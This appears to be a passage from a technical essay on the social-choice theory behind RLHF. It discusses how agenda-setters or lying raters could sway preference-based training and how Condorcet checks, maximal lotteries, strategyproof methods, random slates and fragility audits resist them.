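A developer can sometimes prove that no change to the slate would have altered the result, however much computing power the agenda-setter has. To prove this, the developer needs a response that beats every other available response in majority votes.

### Checking for a Condorcet winner

Suppose Q beats every other response in the pool, including the spares. Whether Q beats another response depends only on how raters order those two, so changing the rest of the slate doesn't affect it. Q is therefore the Condorcet winner of every slate that includes it, and Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs all elect it. An agenda-setter can stop Q from winning only by keeping it off the slate, finding a response outside the pool that beats it, or changing the raters.

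Wide margins make it harder to change the result by adding or removing raters. Each rater added or removed changes any margin by at most one vote, so if Q's narrowest win is by five votes, an agenda-setter must add or remove at least five raters to stop Q from being the Condorcet winner.

The check doesn't require a vote on every pair. A Condorcet winner survives any knockout of majority votes, so the developer can run a knockout and then hold a vote between the survivor and each response it hasn't faced. For the earlier pool of 57 responses, this takes at most 111 votes. With nine raters, that is at most 999 judgements instead of 14,364, which is still a lot for one prompt.

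The developer also has to use a rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Standard reward modelling follows the Borda count, and adding response S made P win a Borda election even though Q was the Condorcet winner.

In the nine-rater cycle, no response passes the check. For such cases, Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest using the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. For example, people may not agree on the best summary of the French Revolution, but a majority may prefer any of several good summaries to all the others. If the whole Smith set is on the slate and no pair ties, adding or removing other responses can't change the Kemeny winner. But in the nine-rater cycle the Smith set contains all three responses, so this rule would require R to be on the slate, and P would win.

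A developer could instead discard prompts that have no Condorcet winner. But then someone who dislikes Q could add R to create a cycle and get the prompt thrown out.

### Choosing by lottery

When the majorities form a cycle, a language model could vary its answers in proportions that no other mixture of answers beats on average. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

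Write $M(y,z)$ for the majority margin of $y$ over $z$, which is negative if $z$ wins. A lottery $L$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $L'$,

$$\sum_{y,z} L(y)\,L'(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0$$

If we draw one response from each lottery and ask the raters to compare them, $L$ does at least as well on average as $L'$.

This is the solution to a game in which two players each secretly pick a response, and the first player scores its majority margin over the other's. In the nine-rater cycle, the first player's scores are:

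| First player picks | Against P | Against R | Against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| R | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | −5 | 0 |

A player who always picks the same response loses to an opponent who knows it. To avoid this, the first player can choose P, R and Q with chances $p$, $r$ and $q$ that give an average score of zero against each response:

$$-3r + q = 0, \qquad 3p - 5q = 0, \qquad -p + 5r = 0$$

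The solution is $p = 5/9$, $r = 1/9$ and $q = 3/9$. Before the agenda-setter added R, the lottery always chose Q, so adding R raises P's chance from zero to 56 per cent. Under Kemeny's rule, adding R makes P win outright. The lottery reduces the agenda-setter's gain but doesn't remove it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it.

Maximal lotteries are quick to compute with linear programming, a standard method, so a developer who adopts them gives up whatever protection Kemeny's hardness provided.

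In return, the developer gets protection against exact copies. In the earlier 13-rater election, copying P made Q the Kemeny winner. The maximal lottery gives P and Q a 5/13 chance each and R a 3/13 chance. If every rater ranks a copy next to P, the two versions share P's 5/13, and Q's and R's chances stay the same.

This protection can fail if even one rater separates the copy from the original. Suppose we add a reworded P to the earlier nine-rater cycle. One of the two raters who rank Q, P, R likes the new wording enough to put it above Q. The other eight rank the two versions of P next to each other, with four preferring each. The reworded version now beats Q by 5 to 4, the original P by 5 to 4 and R by 6 to 3. It is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always chooses it. Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original.

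Other rules that resist exact copies have the same weakness. Delemazure proved that with four or more candidates, removing one of two near-copies can change the result under ranked pairs, single transferable vote and Schulze's rule, no matter how few voters rank another candidate between the two. In the real elections he studied, though, removing one of a pair changed the result less often the closer the two were to exact copies.

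### Training a model towards the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback applies this game to training. The developer uses a preference model that predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a score. The language model then competes against its own answers.

In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested, the model generates several responses and earns a reward for each according to how often people would prefer it to the others. The responses being compared therefore change as the model changes. Once the model stops giving an unpopular answer, it no longer earns any reward for beating that answer.

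The researchers tested the new method on the same favourite-colour question that had exposed the weakness of standard RLHF. The method produced a model that almost always answered blue, the majority's choice, whether or not green was an option. When three equally common rankings formed a cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on green. But the experiment had only three possible answers, and the researchers calculated people's preferences directly from the dataset. A developer with thousands of prompts would need a preference model to predict preferences between answers nobody has compared, and an agenda-setter could still influence what that model learns.

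The exact lottery does prevent one attack on reward models, which is to compare some responses more often than others. The lottery depends only on the margins, so the extra comparisons don't change it as long as the margins are accurate.

Halpern and colleagues also report a theorem by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how far a rule can fall short of the highest achievable average satisfaction. The shortfall is measured by the worst-case ratio of that highest average to the average under the rule. The bounds depend on $\eta$, which measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. When $\eta$ is large, the ratio is at most about $\eta/2$ for maximal lotteries, and no rule using the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a lower one. For standard reward learning without a penalty for changing the model, the ratio can be at least about $\eta$. The main drawback of maximal lotteries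 may be inconsistency, since users who ask the same question can get different answers.

### Encouraging honest feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who lie to influence the trained model. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. The paper shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof, and that a single liar can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, the liar claims to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

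Complete protection from lying can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. With $k$ raters, a strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, or one-ninth with nine raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or choose between two fixed responses. That rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two fixed responses may be almost worthless to everybody.

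They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates separately how much each rater values each feature of a response, then takes the median across raters for each feature. If five raters give humour weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 50, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result.

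Under this method, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each rater judges. The guarantee assumes the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, which may be unrealistic. Other researchers have designed payments that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical.

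Standard training can also discourage lying under some conditions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Pooled training then affects people's average satisfaction exactly as if the developer picked a random rater for each question and copied their choice.

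If raters always choose the option they prefer, they can lie only by choosing the other one, which never helps them. As raters approach this consistency, standard training approaches a strategyproof rule. But raters whose choices vary can gain by exaggerating. Someone who slightly prefers A, and would honestly choose it 60 per cent of the time, can give A more weight by choosing it every time.

This doesn't make the Borda count strategyproof. In the paper's setting, the model roughly reproduces the split among raters. But strong training towards the highest-scoring response can make the model give that response almost every time, even if its lead was narrow, so a rater can still benefit from a lie that changes which response leads.

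Following a random rater can also produce poor results when a few people care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, but it was limited in their four real datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

### Why honest raters aren't enough

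None of these methods stops an agenda-setter who works with honest votes. Suppose the developer picks one of the nine raters at random and uses that rater's favourite response. Nobody has a reason to lie, but adding R still changes the chances:

| Rule | P and Q on the slate | After adding R |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Kemeny ranking | Q always wins | P always wins |
| Maximal lottery | Q always wins | P 5/9, Q 3/9, R 1/9 |
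| Random rater's favourite | P 4/9, Q 5/9 | P 4/9, Q 2/9, R 3/9 |

When a randomly chosen rater picks the winner, adding R can't increase P's chance of winning, but it takes votes from Q. P goes from slightly less likely to win than Q to twice as likely.

The agenda-setter can also choose the raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that standard training already gives people unequal influence, depending on who joins the labelling pool, and that whoever sets how much influence each person has gains power. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the comparisons as given. Their protection against lying depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover the possible features, so an agenda-setter might weaken it by assigning comparisons that cover only a few.

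### Taking the choice away from the agenda-setter

A developer could have software draw each slate at random from a pool, or ask an independent group to choose it. The argument for this is based on how the attacks work, not on a trial. An agenda-setter can search the pool for the few spares that would help, but a random draw will usually miss them. Random draws would still change some results, but they wouldn't consistently favour the agenda-setter's side.

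Random selection protects against someone who chooses from the pool, but not against someone who fills it. If half the pool consists of versions of P, random slates will contain many of them. Weighting similar responses less, as Procaccia and colleagues propose, could help. Random selection also prevents honest developers from choosing comparisons carefully, which they often do to learn more from a limited number of judgements.

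Publishing the selection rule in advance would make it harder to change the slate after seeing the votes. An outsider would also need the pool, the random numbers and a record of exclusions to check that the developer had followed the rule. Developers could take the same precautions when choosing raters. A published rule can still be biased, and publishing it may help outsiders plan an attack, so these measures mainly make interference easier to detect.

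### Auditing how fragile a result is

An auditor could look for the smallest change that would alter the result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed such an audit for votes in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, because trying every small group of votes would take too long. It then removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to check whether the order has changed. Checking first place and the top five in a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer. Every reversal the method reports is real, but it can miss others.

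The rankings from MT-bench, another test of language models, were more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench used expert raters and carefully written prompts. A developer can use a fragile result to decide where to collect more votes, though it doesn't prove that anyone interfered.

Their audit removes votes, but the same idea could apply to the responses on a slate. Under the Borda count, an auditor can sort the spares as an attacker would and add them one at a time, starting with those that help P most, until P overtakes Q. The number added is the minimum needed. Under exact Kemeny voting, the auditor could use the same solvers as an attacker. With a short slate and only a few permitted additions, this takes seconds once the majority margins are known.

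When an election is computationally hard, the auditor has a harder job than the attacker, because certifying the result means ruling out every permitted change. Kemeny's hardness can therefore prevent a developer from checking whether a result is safe, even when an attacker might find a successful change by luck.

A weak search can also give false reassurance. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this problem in auctions designed by machine learning. Developers test these auctions by searching for profitable lies, and if the search misses the best ones, the auction looks safer than it is. The paper lists auditing and certifying learned voting rules among the field's open problems. An audit of a slate also covers only the responses already in the pool, and an attacker with a language model can write another one afterwards.
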